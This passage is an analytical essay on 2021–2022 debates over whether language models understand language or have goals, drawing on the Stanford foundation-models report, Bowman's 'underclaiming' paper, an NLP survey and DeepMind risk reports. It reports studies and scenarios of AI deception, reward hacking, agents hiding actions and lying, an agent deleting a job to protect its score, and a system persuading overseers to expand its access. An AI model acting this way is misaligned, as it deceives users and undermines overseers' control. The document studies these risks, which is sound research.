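| Optimisation artefact | Their apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Wounded | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process is the wrong kind to count as reasoning | Alive | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | They cannot really update their beliefs | Alive | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no genuine goals | Alive | Ill |
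| Social-normative | They cannot be accountable or hold a social role | Alive | Caged, cannot be killed |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Immortal | Cannot be killed |

The Markovian version is named after Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the current state. A simple text generator of this type keeps a table of how often each word followed each short run of words. This method quickly fails as the runs get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴, or 6.25 × 10¹⁸, possible runs of just four tokens, so almost every long prompt is new and has no entry in the table. A modern model has to work out its probabilities in some other way, and Manheim points to the rich internal representations it learns in training.

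He thinks the wording of the 2021 definition describes a Markov chain. That seems unfair, because the parrot passage contrasts older models, which usually used five words or fewer of context, with newer ones that use much longer stretches of text. He concedes that his criticism may be unfair to a paper meant mainly to warn of concrete dangers.

Manheim respects the social-normative version most, and it is close to the footnote on accountability. It holds that reasoning partly consists in giving reasons to other people and answering for them. No improvement in a model's abilities can refute that. But Manheim points out that this version then concerns the model's standing among people, not its abilities, and that withholding this standing is society's decision.

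The teleological version matters most for agentic risk. It holds that training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error, but the model pursues nothing when people use it, so it has no ends of its own and is not an agent. Manheim argues that anyone who still believes this must also accept that behaviour that serves a user's goals can never amount to having goals, and that putting the model inside software that lets it act makes no difference.

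He counters this with research on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. He also cites studies in which agents with more freedom hid what they were doing and lied about it. He labels the claim "ill" in his table, but in the text he says it is dead if it is empirical. If it is about what deserves to be called a goal, he thinks it reduces to the spiritual version.

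Of the evidence he mentions, emergent misalignment shows less about goals than an agent that conceals its actions over several steps, because a model that behaves badly in many settings may have picked up a general manner rather than an aim. The choice between his two readings matters more. Someone can always maintain that a machine's goals are not genuine, and may be right, but this gives no reassurance, because an agent that removes an engineer's permissions does the same damage either way.

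Manheim finds three of the seven claims in the 2021 paper: the unreasoning, optimisation-artefact and social-normative versions. He does not find the teleological one, which fits a plain reading of the harms and recommendations in the paper. A commenter on his post noted that his list of seven leaves out grounding, the connection between words and things that was central to the octopus argument.

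He calls the people who use the slogan a "conflationary alliance", Andrew Critch's term for a group whose members stay united because each understands a key word differently. The Markovian version suits critics who want to say that the models are simple, and the social-normative version suits those who want someone held responsible for what the models produce. He says the teleological version attracts both people who dismiss talk of growing agency and safety researchers who worry about goal-directed systems. He doesn't explain why it attracts the safety researchers, but presumably they would like developers to build systems without goals, as Bengio and colleagues proposed with Scientist AI.

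So two people can agree that a model is a stochastic parrot when one means that it is nothing to fear and the other means that it should remain one. They would give opposite advice about connecting it to a hospital's servers. Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, has also diverged from the others by warning against building fully autonomous agents.

Manheim adds that the ambiguity lets a critic who loses the argument on one version move to another without saying so, though he does not show a particular critic doing this. Singal (2026), in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, compares the phrase to political slogans that people support or oppose without saying what they think the slogans mean.

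*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that people who know little about language models and think of them as parrots might underestimate what they can do, become more exposed to the risks, and see less need for regulation. This conjecture is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence that anyone has reacted that way. The 2021 authors wanted more caution and asked whether policy could regulate the use of large models, so if their phrase did have this effect, it worked against their aims.

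## The 2021 Stanford report that named foundation models

In March 2021, the month Bender and colleagues presented the parrot paper, a group of students, faculty and researchers at Stanford University began meeting to discuss the same kind of model. By August they had a research centre, a 212-page report and a new name for these models, "foundation models". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) cites the parrot paper in its first paragraph as an example of the scrutiny such models were under. More than 100 people wrote the report's 26 sections. Each section has its own authors, and not all of them hold every view in the report. Two small teams wrote most of the material on understanding and goals.

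### One model, many uses

The report defines a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at large scale, and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything by hand. To train BERT, for example, Google's researchers hid words in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts" and scored the model on guessing them. The report's other main examples are GPT-3 and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with text. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks and self-supervision had both existed for decades, and that the novelty lay in the scale and the range of uses.

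The report defines "foundation model" loosely. The introduction says these models are "generally" trained with self-supervision, while the section on understanding treats self-supervision as the one feature they all share and adds that no precise technical definition exists. This looseness mattered more once lawmakers became interested in the term.

Emergence, one of the report's two organising ideas, means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. The main example is in-context learning. GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, with no further training. Nobody had specifically trained it to do this or expected it to.

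Homogenization means that more and more applications rest on the same methods, and eventually on the same models. In the 1990s machine learning let engineers use one learning algorithm for many problems. Around 2010 deep learning let them use one network design. With foundation models they began to reuse the trained model itself, and by 2021 almost all the leading language-processing systems were adaptations of BERT or a handful of others. Improvements to BERT could therefore spread through the whole field, and so could its biases. Bommasani and colleagues worry most about the combination of emergence and homogenization, because emergence makes a model's flaws hard to know and homogenization copies them into the systems built on it.

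### Why "foundation"

Bommasani and colleagues wanted a word that people outside machine learning would grasp, and found a fault in each existing term.

- "Language model" was too narrow, since developers were training similar models on images, speech and protein sequences.
- "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described the technique but missed how far it had changed the way people build AI systems.
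- "General-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" caught the variety of uses but suggested a finished product.
- "Task-agnostic model" described the training and left out the consequences for applications.

Bommasani and Liang, in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), recall several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidate names, including "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". They chose "foundation" partly because a foundation is unfinished and of little use until somebody builds on it. It also has to be sound, because a bad one can ruin everything above it. They did not intend the name to imply that the models were trustworthy, and the Stanford report acknowledges that nobody could yet say whether they were.

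### Where an unfinished model leaves the question of goals

The report divides the life of a foundation model into five stages: people create data, curate it into datasets, train the model, adapt it to a use, and deploy the result. Different organisations may handle different stages. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a question such as whether a model is ethical needs an answer for each stage, and that it is easier to reason about a particular system with particular users than about a model that could be put to any use. They allow that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if the people adapting it take proper precautions.

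The same reasoning applies to goals. With the hospital agent that deletes a maintenance job to protect its uptime score, one company might have trained the underlying model and another might have connected it to software that runs commands, while the hospital chose the target. In the Stanford report's scheme, the model is one component, and the target was added later. Anyone who wants to know what the system pursues should look at what people built on the model and what they asked it to do.

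At the report's launch workshop, Michael Bernstein, a co-author, said that easier access to a technology brings wide adoption and unintended uses. Schaeffer (2021), in *Stanford's Workshop on Foundation Models*, noted that within five years everyone might have a personal GPT-3 to manage their email and Twitter accounts. A base model's developer could hardly foresee the goals of all those assistants.

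But it doesn't follow that the base model contributes nothing. The report's section on theory describes adaptation as a constrained search:

γ* = argmin L(γ, θ) subject to C(γ; θ) ≤ c

θ stands for the parameters of the pretrained model, γ for the adapted parameters, L for the error on examples of the new task, and C for a measure of complexity that the search keeps below a limit c. In fine-tuning, C can measure how far γ is from θ, so that the developer looks for the model that performs best on the new task among those fairly close to the original. Behavior that the new examples don't test may well survive fine-tuning, and prompting, which this formula leaves out, changes no parameters at all. If a model learned to mislead people during pretraining, a hospital appointment system built on it could inherit that behavior even though nobody at the hospital asked for it. Homogenization, the report's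 second theme, is therefore a reason not to leave goals entirely to the people downstream.

### An open verdict on understanding

Christopher Potts and five co-authors wrote the section on the philosophy of understanding. They write that the best models lapse into the kind of incoherence that suggests they are "merely 'stochastic parrots'". They ask whether these lapses reveal a permanent limit, and conclude that scepticism about future models "may be premature". They don't find it obvious that foundation models alone could ever understand language, but they know of no definitive reason why the models couldn't. Potts had said much the same in 2020.

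*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* distinguishes three accounts of understanding. Under internalism, a system understands "coconut" when the word calls up the right internal concept. Under referentialism, the system must be in a position to know what would make a sentence such as "there is a coconut on the beach" true. Under pragmatism, the system only needs to be disposed to use the word properly, by drawing sensible inferences and making suitable replies, whatever happens inside it.

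Potts and colleagues read the octopus story as a mixture of referentialism and pragmatism, since the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts and bears eventually leads it to give a bad answer. They accept that it lacks crucial information, but argue that a foundation model need not learn from text alone. If the cable also carried images, sound and sensor readings from the islands, and the octopus learned which words went with which signals, the remaining obstacle might be the practical one of getting enough data. They add that Bender and Koller seem to allow for this.

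The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Potts and colleagues dispute little of the argument about text. They point out that the new, wider class of models includes many that the argument doesn't cover. They concede that a model with only linguistic input might be fundamentally limited in learning to refer, and cite the proof by Merrill and colleagues, though they note that it rests on very strong assumptions.

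They also acknowledge that it would be hard to test whether a model understands language. When a system beats the estimated human score on a test of understanding, researchers generally conclude that the test was flawed. If pragmatism is right, enough good behaviour is all that understanding requires. On the other two accounts, a crude system might pass a behavioural test by exploiting gaps in it and a capable one might fail, so researchers would have to examine the model's internal representations and perhaps intervene on them.

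The choice between these accounts affects safety. A system that understood language in the pragmatist sense would be no easier to trust or interpret, because that account doesn't require any particular internal workings. A system that understood language in the internalist sense might be more predictable and easier to control, if engineers could find and interpret its model of the world. Potts and colleagues also observe that understanding isn't enough for trust, since people who understand a language use it to deceive.

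### Goals, deception and loss of control

Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote the section on AI safety. They described the field's best outcome as a solution to the control problem, which is how to get the benefits of an advanced AI system while keeping enough control over it to avoid a global catastrophe. They thought the models of 2021 might be far from posing such risks. They called the risks more speculative than misuse or security failures, but far greater in magnitude.

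Safety researchers had concentrated on reinforcement learning, where they feared that an agent would resist any attempt to change its goal. Tamkin and colleagues argue that goal-directed behaviour "may emerge" even when a model is trained only to predict text. People write to persuade, for example, so a model that predicts persuasive writing well may acquire a general ability to reason and argue, and use that ability when the context calls for it. Their second example is a robot that learns by imitating videos of people, which might try to knock out its operator if the videos include boxing matches.

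These are thought experiments, and the boxing robot is the weaker one, because repeating a movement in the wrong place is closer to malfunctioning than to pursuing an aim. A model that adjusts its arguments until the reader gives way would be pursuing an outcome, though Tamkin and colleagues don't claim that any model did this in 2021.

The Decision Transformer gives them firmer support. Researchers trained this model on records of an agent's actions, each labelled with the total reward the agent went on to earn. When prompted with a high reward, the model produces actions that tend to earn one. It is still only continuing a sequence, but its actions pursue a score, which leaves it open to the same reward hacking as in reinforcement learning. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a system trained by prediction cannot behave as if it had goals.

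Tamkin and colleagues describe two ways a foundation model might learn to deceive. It might pick up deception from human data, or developers might train it to pursue goals in rich simulated worlds alongside many other agents, which could encourage deception, persuasion and strategic planning. They add that nobody knew how to supervise a system whose work people cannot judge, such as one that proposes novel chemical reactions.

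"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" also urges caution about claims that a model can't do something. GPT-3 became much better at addition when people put commas in the numbers. Since nobody can try every prompt, failure on a few is weak evidence of inability, which makes it harder to rule out dangerous abilities. The same objection applies to the octopus paper's bear test.

Tamkin and colleagues, however, describe two routes to catastrophe, and neither involves a model escaping human control to pursue its own goals. In the first, a model built into many critical systems fails in the same way in all of them. Suppose a power station has three safety checks, each of which misses one dangerous fault in 100. If the checks fail independently, all three miss about one fault in a million. If they are adapted from one model and share its blind spot, they could all miss one in 100.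 In the second, people choose a bad goal: institutions use foundation models to maximise something simple, such as profit or GDP, and damage the environment or international relations in the process.

The report does not treat foundation models as mere tools. Its safety section anticipates that goals might arise inside the models and takes deception seriously. But its account of possible catastrophes focuses mostly on misuse and poor engineering, and it largely leaves readers to work out how emergent goals could lead to loss of control.

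Steinhardt (2021), a machine learning researcher, argued in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that the report had the right two themes but had not followed them to their conclusions. He takes emergence to mean a qualitative change that comes from increasing a quantity, as when ice melts. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic had appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size, and he expected some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to appear just as suddenly. He also expected deception as systems became better at planning and more aware of their surroundings. One reason he gave, which the report's safety section lacks, was that developers were increasingly training models on human ratings, and a model can improve its ratings by misleading the people who score it.

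Steinhardt argued that homogenization makes all this harder to fix, because a society that has built a few models into its infrastructure can't easily start again. He estimated that a new capability takes six months to five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. The complaint is a little unfair to Tamkin and colleagues, who do discuss deception, but it applies better to the introduction, where the flaw that homogenization spreads is mainly bias.

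### The quarrel over the name

Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) presented the Stanford report as a warning, but many researchers took the report as an advertisement, mainly because of the word "foundation."

Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, an essay for The Gradient that Stanford republished, report that the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik told the launch workshop in August that the models were "castles in the air" with "no foundations whatsoever". His written statement, *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021), is milder. He likes the idea of training one big model and adapting it, and points out that his own group did something similar for recognising objects in images in 2014. He objects to the suggestion that language models are a template for all AI research, though he allows that this may be a stronger claim than the report intended.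 He thinks intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that language models are useful but lack this grounding. He wants universities to pursue a range of approaches, because in forty years he has seen the field over-invest in whatever was current.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, compare foundation models with operating systems. Programmers can build a word processor on an operating system because it stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability, but GPT-3 had no comparable reliability. When they gave it a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis list seven things a real foundation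 for AI would need, including a running model of the world, common sense and an ability to reason about human values. They also ask why anyone would give such a grand name to something whose own sponsors could not vouch for its quality.

Marcus and Davis's essay is an early case of the parrot phrase being used to make a different point from the original paper's. They credit Gebru and her collaborators with the view that these systems mimic well but lack the understanding that *general* AI will require. The parrot paper was about language models and their costs, and its argument does not depend on what general AI will require. Marcus and Davis also considered the models dangerous, citing a test in which GPT-3, answering as a medical adviser, encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide. They were worried about unreliability, which can make a system dangerous even if it isn't pursuing anything.

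One of their complaints was that foundation models had no natural way to use a database, and so couldn't do everyday tasks such as converting 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner. The obvious remedy is software that lets the model issue commands, but that also turns it into an agent.

AI ethics researchers also objected that the name served the models' owners. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, called the new term an attempt at "erasure". She said that someone who searched for it would not find the history of Gebru's dismissal. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called it a brilliant public relations stunt that made the models seem inevitable. Bender asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions about how to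 develop the models. GPT-3 had reportedly cost $12 million to train, and Whittaker warned that schemes to give more researchers access to such resources could increase the power of the few companies that control them.

Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio applied the objection to education in a commentary that Stanford also published, *In response to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (2021). They feared that a few models would spread one idea of good teaching, and that teachers would have a say only after others had made the important choices about data and design. This is a strong reply to the notion that an unfinished model leaves its users free to decide what it becomes. They also criticized the report for using "understanding" both for what students gain from a lesson and for what a model does with the subject matter, which might lead teachers to trust the models too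 much. They supported this with the octopus paper, but stretched Bender and Koller's argument about systems trained only on linguistic form to cover language-processing systems in general.

Bommasani and Liang answered the critics in October 2021. They quoted Malik approvingly on grounding but replied that foundation models can have it. CLIP had learned from images with text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. They denied that the current path was inevitable and said their centre included sceptics. They also distinguished "foundation" from "foundational". People can speak of shaky foundations, they wrote, but "shaky and foundational" sounds wrong, so the name implied neither soundness nor a claim to be the basis of AI.

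The reply about grounding is good, though it applies more to CLIP than to GPT-3. The point about grammar is weak, because hardly anyone notices the distinction between "foundation" and "foundational". Bommasani and Liang concede that many people find "foundational model" more natural, Axios referred to "foundational AI systems" on the day of the launch, and Davis told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that the models were "not foundational for AI, or anything else".

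They granted the risk of erasure and answered that writers should keep the history in view. They also argued that the name makes the existing criticisms more serious, since a biased model matters more when thousands of products are built on it. That seems right for readers of the report, who encounter the parrot paper in its first paragraph, but less so for someone who knows the term only from a company's product page.

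Their reply covers grounding, inevitability, research diversity, the role of people and the name "foundation models". It does not discuss Steinhardt's predictions about deception, although they thank him for his commentary.

### The report beside the parrot paper

The two documents appeared five months apart and deal largely with the same models. Bender and colleagues deny that language models have any understanding, while Bommasani and colleagues leave the question open, saying the answer depends on the training data and on which account of understanding is correct.

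The two papers differ more on goals. The parrot paper denies communicative intent and has almost nothing on goal-directed behaviour. The Stanford safety section is almost entirely about goal-directed behaviour, and it bases its conclusion on a fact the parrot paper stresses, that these models learn by predicting human text. The Stanford report does not support the view that language models can't have goals, though its talk of components and unfinished models might suggest that it does.

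The two framings are harder to compare on recombination. Potts and colleagues describe the sole objective of self-supervision as learning abstract patterns of co-occurrence, which sounds close to stitching forms together by probability. But the report uses "emergence" for abilities that this objective doesn't obviously lead one to expect, and the usual example is GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised by this ability and did not claim to explain it, so in 2021 it was evidence against a crude version of the recombination claim but did not refute a careful one.

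Both documents hold people responsible. Bender and colleagues address researchers and the organisations that deploy models. Bommasani and colleagues spread responsibility over the five stages, which is more accurate about how the industry works but lets each participant blame another. The company that trained the model can say it was unfinished, and the company that adapted it can say the flaw was already there. The Stanford philosophers also raise a possibility absent from the parrot paper, that people may one day want to hold artificial agents accountable for what they say, and that this may require the agents to have understanding.

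## The 2021 warning against understating what language models can do

The Stanford safety section had warned that a model's failure on a few prompts is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Two months later, in October 2021, Samuel Bowman accused his own field, natural language processing (NLP), of ignoring this kind of warning in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that researchers who were tired of hype had begun to describe language models as worse than they were. He called this "underclaiming" and thought it left people unprepared for the harm such systems were already doing and for the greater harm that better ones might do.

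### How papers understate ability

One of Bowman's cases starts with a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who later co-wrote the Stanford report. They automatically altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled software but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, which halved the errors on the altered test. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Linzen's general complaint may well have been true in 2020, since the newer model still scored 20 points lower on the altered test, but the 2017 result couldn't show that.

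Even careful studies of language models tend to cover old ones. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, five covered only BERT, and the median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. BERT does slightly worse than chance on one test of common-sense reasoning, while DeBERTa, a later model with a nearly identical design, scores 96%. Anyone who reads this literature widely will therefore compare the newest models' successes with the failures of models two or three years older.

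Some tests also include only questions that a model has already answered wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and test writers try 2,000 questions on it and keep only the 100 it gets wrong. The model scores zero on the resulting test, and a similar model will do almost as badly, although both are usually right. Because people often disagree about the correct answer, the same method could produce a test on which a careful human scores zero. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability, yet one paper he cites relied on them to claim that language models ignore negation.

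Bowman makes a related complaint about the parrot paper. Bender and colleagues supported their statement that "no actual language understanding is taking place" with results on data that other researchers had filtered by using weak models to decide which questions to drop. Bowman grants that this method does not guarantee a score of zero, but says it can still distort scores by an arbitrary amount. His objection weakens the experimental support for the statement but not the octopus argument behind it.

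The last problem is loose citation, and the octopus paper is his main example. Bowman accepts its argument under some definitions of meaning, but points out that it has no bearing on how well a model can do tasks that take place entirely in text. By Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program could use a rich internal model of the world and still translate without reference to meaning, if it had built that model from text alone. Some papers cited the argument as a finding about performance. Jang and Lukasiewicz used it to motivate a new training technique, but their technique also used only text, so it couldn't have solved the problem the argument describes.

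Bowman is generous to Bender and Koller here. They did predict that language models would fail at arithmetic and at advising someone facing a bear, so readers had some reason to take their argument as a claim about performance.

These cases show that respected papers understated what models could do. They are weaker evidence of how often this happened, because Bowman chose most of the papers himself, and he checked his random sample of ten for the age of the models rather than the accuracy of the claims.

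As a remedy, he proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to keep those in the next model while fixing the failures.

### Who pays for an understatement

Bowman expects it to backfire if researchers try to discourage companies from using biased software by stressing how badly it works, because a system can be useful to the company that runs it and harmful to somebody else. For example, researchers might tell a firm that the language model it uses to screen job applications doesn't understand language, while managers can see that it saves them days of work and finds good candidates. The managers then have less reason to listen when the same researchers say that it marks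 women down. This is a plausible account of how people respond to experts, though Bowman doesn't document a case.

He then discusses larger risks that he says the NLP literature rarely covered. He summarises AI safety researchers' arguments about wrong objectives and power-seeking, along with two other worries. The organisations that first build very capable AI might become too powerful for anyone to hold to account, and dangerous flaws might be hard to notice in advance because nobody can directly see why a neural network produces a given output.

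Bowman says that none of these arguments is conclusive but that all had survived straightforward attempts to refute them, and he doesn't ask his colleagues to accept them. One foundation had already spent more than $200 million on such risks, and since GPT-3 the researchers it funded had increasingly studied language models, with little contact with specialists in them. If the worries are sound, he argues, NLP should move effort from building bigger models to interpreting and controlling them. If they are mistaken, specialists could save a great deal of money, and perhaps prevent some bad regulation, by showing why. Both jobs require an accurate account of what the models can do. This is the best part of the paper, because the argument applies equally to readers who think the catastrophe far-fetched and those who don't.

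There is little evidence that underclaiming led anyone to dismiss the danger. Bowman warns against the complacent view that worrying about powerful AI is like worrying about "overpopulation on mars", a comparison he takes from the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng. But Ng made the remark in 2015, three years before BERT and six before the parrot paper, so the work Bowman criticises can't have caused it. Bowman names nobody who dismissed catastrophic risk because of a paper that understated a model's abilities, and his 2021 claim was a forecast of what such papers would do.

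### The case against hype

Others thought exaggeration was the larger problem, and Bowman cites Bender and Koller and Bender and colleagues on the harm it does. Exaggeration can hurt people quickly, when someone trusts a system with a decision it can't handle. DeepMind researchers Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues made this point in their December 2021 report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They warned that people who talk to a human-sounding chatbot may assume it also has empathy or sound reasoning, and might ask it for psychotherapy. They cite research in which people gave more credence to information from more human-like chatbots, even when they knew they were talking to software.

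Someone who holds this view could add that companies pay for publicity, which a sceptical conference paper does little to offset. Bowman concedes much of this. He thinks hype is probably worst in company publicity and the press but also affects research, and he cites a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation. He also accepts that extreme scepticism about new results is rational, because high scores on popular tests have so often led to disappointment.

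He replies that understating what models can do doesn't cancel out exaggeration. That seems right, since the two mislead different people about different decisions. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know that it gives dangerous advice, and a government planning ten years ahead needs to know that later models may be far more capable.

### What researchers in the field believed in 2022

In May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, a group that included Bowman asked NLP researchers for their views on these disputes and what they thought their colleagues believed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports on 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey. Those 327 had each co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and they were about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

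Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, fully or weakly, and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. The percentages leave out anyone who declined to take a side.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
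| Larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on scores in standard tests | 88% | 65% |

Researchers were about evenly split on the octopus paper's conclusion about understanding, and they knew it. The share who agreed that a model could understand language rose to 67% when the model also learned from images or other sensory data, the same exception that Potts and colleagues had made in the Stanford report. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should. Many complained about this, though only 3 to 5% called any of the questions on understanding ill-posed. The even split may therefore reflect disagreement about the word as much as about the models.

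Respondents were also divided on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey again did not define. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards it. Respondents guessed that their colleagues would be similarly divided.

Respondents were much less accurate about scale. On average they expected almost half of their colleagues to believe that bigger versions of existing methods would be enough, but only 17% did, the widest gap in the survey. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may be an artefact, because people who are unsure tend to guess near 50%. But if researchers did believe that half the field had so much faith in scale, they had a motive to stress failures. That might help to explain the papers Bowman complained about, though the survey included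 no question about this.

On the catastrophe question, 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison, so Michael and colleagues think the figure understates how many were seriously worried. Others objected to the word "decisions", saying that people should not describe AI systems as having the agency to decide anything, because every such decision goes back to human choices about data, design and deployment.

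That objection expresses the tool view, so some NLP researchers held that view a year after the parrot paper. But the question doesn't measure belief in agentic risk. Someone could have agreed with the statement while worrying only about accidents, such as a missile-warning system with no goals of its own causing a nuclear war by mistaking a flock of geese for an attack.

The survey also gives some evidence on whether people who doubted that language models understand language also doubted that they are dangerous. People who thought text-only models could understand language were more likely to see recent work as progress towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). The link between understanding and catastrophe was weaker. It isn't among the 20 strongest correlations between different parts of the survey that Michael and colleagues list, the last of which is about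 0.28. They also found a small cluster of respondents who thought that most NLP research is of dubious value and that a catastrophe is plausible.

Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely than respondents overall to find a catastrophe plausible. This does not fit the usual division between ethics researchers, who worry about marginalised people, and safety researchers, who worry about disaster. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because the technology has already harmed them.

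All the figures need some caution because people chose whether to take part. Of the respondents, 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Americans were twice as likely as Europeans to say that text-only models could understand language (61% against 31%), so a more representative sample might have put the overall share below half.

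### Harm through text alone

Bowman mentioned that a system that interacts with people only through text could still develop dangerous subgoals. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind had discussed this at length in *Alignment of Language Agents*, published in March 2021, the month of the parrot paper's conference. They define a language agent as a machine learning system whose only action is to produce text. This is a loose use of "agent", since it includes GPT-3 answering a single question.

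Until then, most safety research had imagined systems that act directly on the world, such as a cleaning robot. An influential 2016 research agenda held that systems which only speak or recommend had relatively little potential for harm, and Kenton and colleagues set out to challenge this. They trace the danger to the designer, who may supply poor data, set up the training badly or fail to foresee the situations the system will meet, so that the system does something harmful that nobody asked for. Like Bender and colleagues, they hold people responsible, but their account also allows for behaviour that no person chose.

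Their definition of deception is especially useful because it requires no intent. They adapt it from biologists who study animal signals. A system deceives a person when three things are true:

1. the person registers something, Y, from the system, which may be its silence;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant that X is true;
3. X is false.

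The benefit can be whatever the system's training rewards. Suppose a phone company trains a chatbot to keep customers, and scores it by how many cancel. The chatbot falsely tells a customer that cancelling takes ninety days, and she gives up. By this definition, the chatbot has deceived her. Giving her the wrong opening hours, with no effect on its score, would have been only an error. Kenton and colleagues make this distinction because a designer can change what a system gains from lying, but can't remove every mistake.

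The chatbot can deceive without communicative intent or any idea what "ninety days" means, so the arguments in the octopus and parrot papers don't rule out this kind of deception. Kenton and colleagues chose their definition of deception partly because it is hard to establish whether a system intends anything. Their similar definition of manipulation works less well. It covers any response from a person that benefits the system and that the system gets by, for instance, bypassing the person's rational judgement. They admit that this may include responses to a sad story or a good joke.

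They had some evidence that text systems behave this way. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained programs to bargain with one another in text and rewarded them for good deals. The programs learned to deceive because it got them better deals, although nobody had designed them to. They also drifted into a private jargon that people couldn't follow, because the reward didn't require intelligible English. The result was modest, and Bowman cites headlines such as "Facebook Shuts Down AI Robot After It Creates Its Own Language" as an example of hype.

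In another experiment, researchers trained a program to write summaries that would get high scores from a second program, which predicted human ratings. With enough training, the summaries got high predicted ratings but low real ones, an example of reward hacking in ordinary prose. Neither experiment harmed anyone, and neither program resembled a general chatbot.

The most dramatic danger on the list was the hypothetical case of a sufficiently capable text system persuading its human overseer to give it access to the internet or to machinery. Kenton and colleagues concede that a system limited to text is arguably safer than one that acts, and that the distinction is fuzzy because anyone could connect the text output to a device. The second concession turned out to matter more than the scenario, because developers went on to connect language models to software without any model having to persuade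 them.

### A catalogue of risks with little about goals

Four of the language agents paper's six authors also worked on DeepMind's December report, by Weidinger and colleagues, which sorts 21 risks into six areas. These are discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from conversation with human-like systems, and environmental and economic harms.

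Much of this was the agenda of AI ethics. Weidinger and colleagues cite the parrot paper on language that excludes people and on who gains from the technology and who is harmed by it. They also extended its argument about energy. Bender and colleagues had looked mainly at training, but Amazon and Nvidia had estimated that running finished models accounted for 80 to 90% of machine learning computation, so widespread use might harm the environment more than training did.

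Weidinger and colleagues name a mechanism for each of the six areas, such as a model reproducing prejudice in its training data or a person using it for fraud. None of the six involves a system pursuing its own aim. They deliberately leave out risks that depend on abilities several years away or on the superhuman systems Bostrom had described, and refer readers to Kenton and colleagues, among others, for some of these. They discuss learned deception only when describing chatbots that coax private information out of users. There they cite the bargaining experiment and suggest that a chatbot could learn to nudge or deceive people in the same way.

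Weidinger and colleagues say more about the danger of believing in machine agency. If people see a chatbot as having intentions, they may hold it responsible for what it does and excuse its developers, which earlier work cited by Weidinger and colleagues calls "agency washing". Their concern is close to what Bender would later say about calling software an agent. It is also compatible with the definition of deception that four of them had just helped to write, which lets a developer say "our chatbot deceives customers" without suggesting that the chatbot is to blame.

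The division of labour was reasonable for a report that DeepMind began in autumn 2020 and finished the following summer. Weidinger and colleagues called it a snapshot and expected to update it. But many people used the catalogue, and those who used nothing else would find little about systems with goals. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from published lists, used a version of it as the initial framework because it was among the most cited in the compilers' review and covered areas that other lists shared. That version still had six areas, none of them for systems that pursue unintended goals, so the compilers began sorting the field's risks without an obvious place for agentic risk.

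## The 2022 claim that Google's LaMDA was sentient
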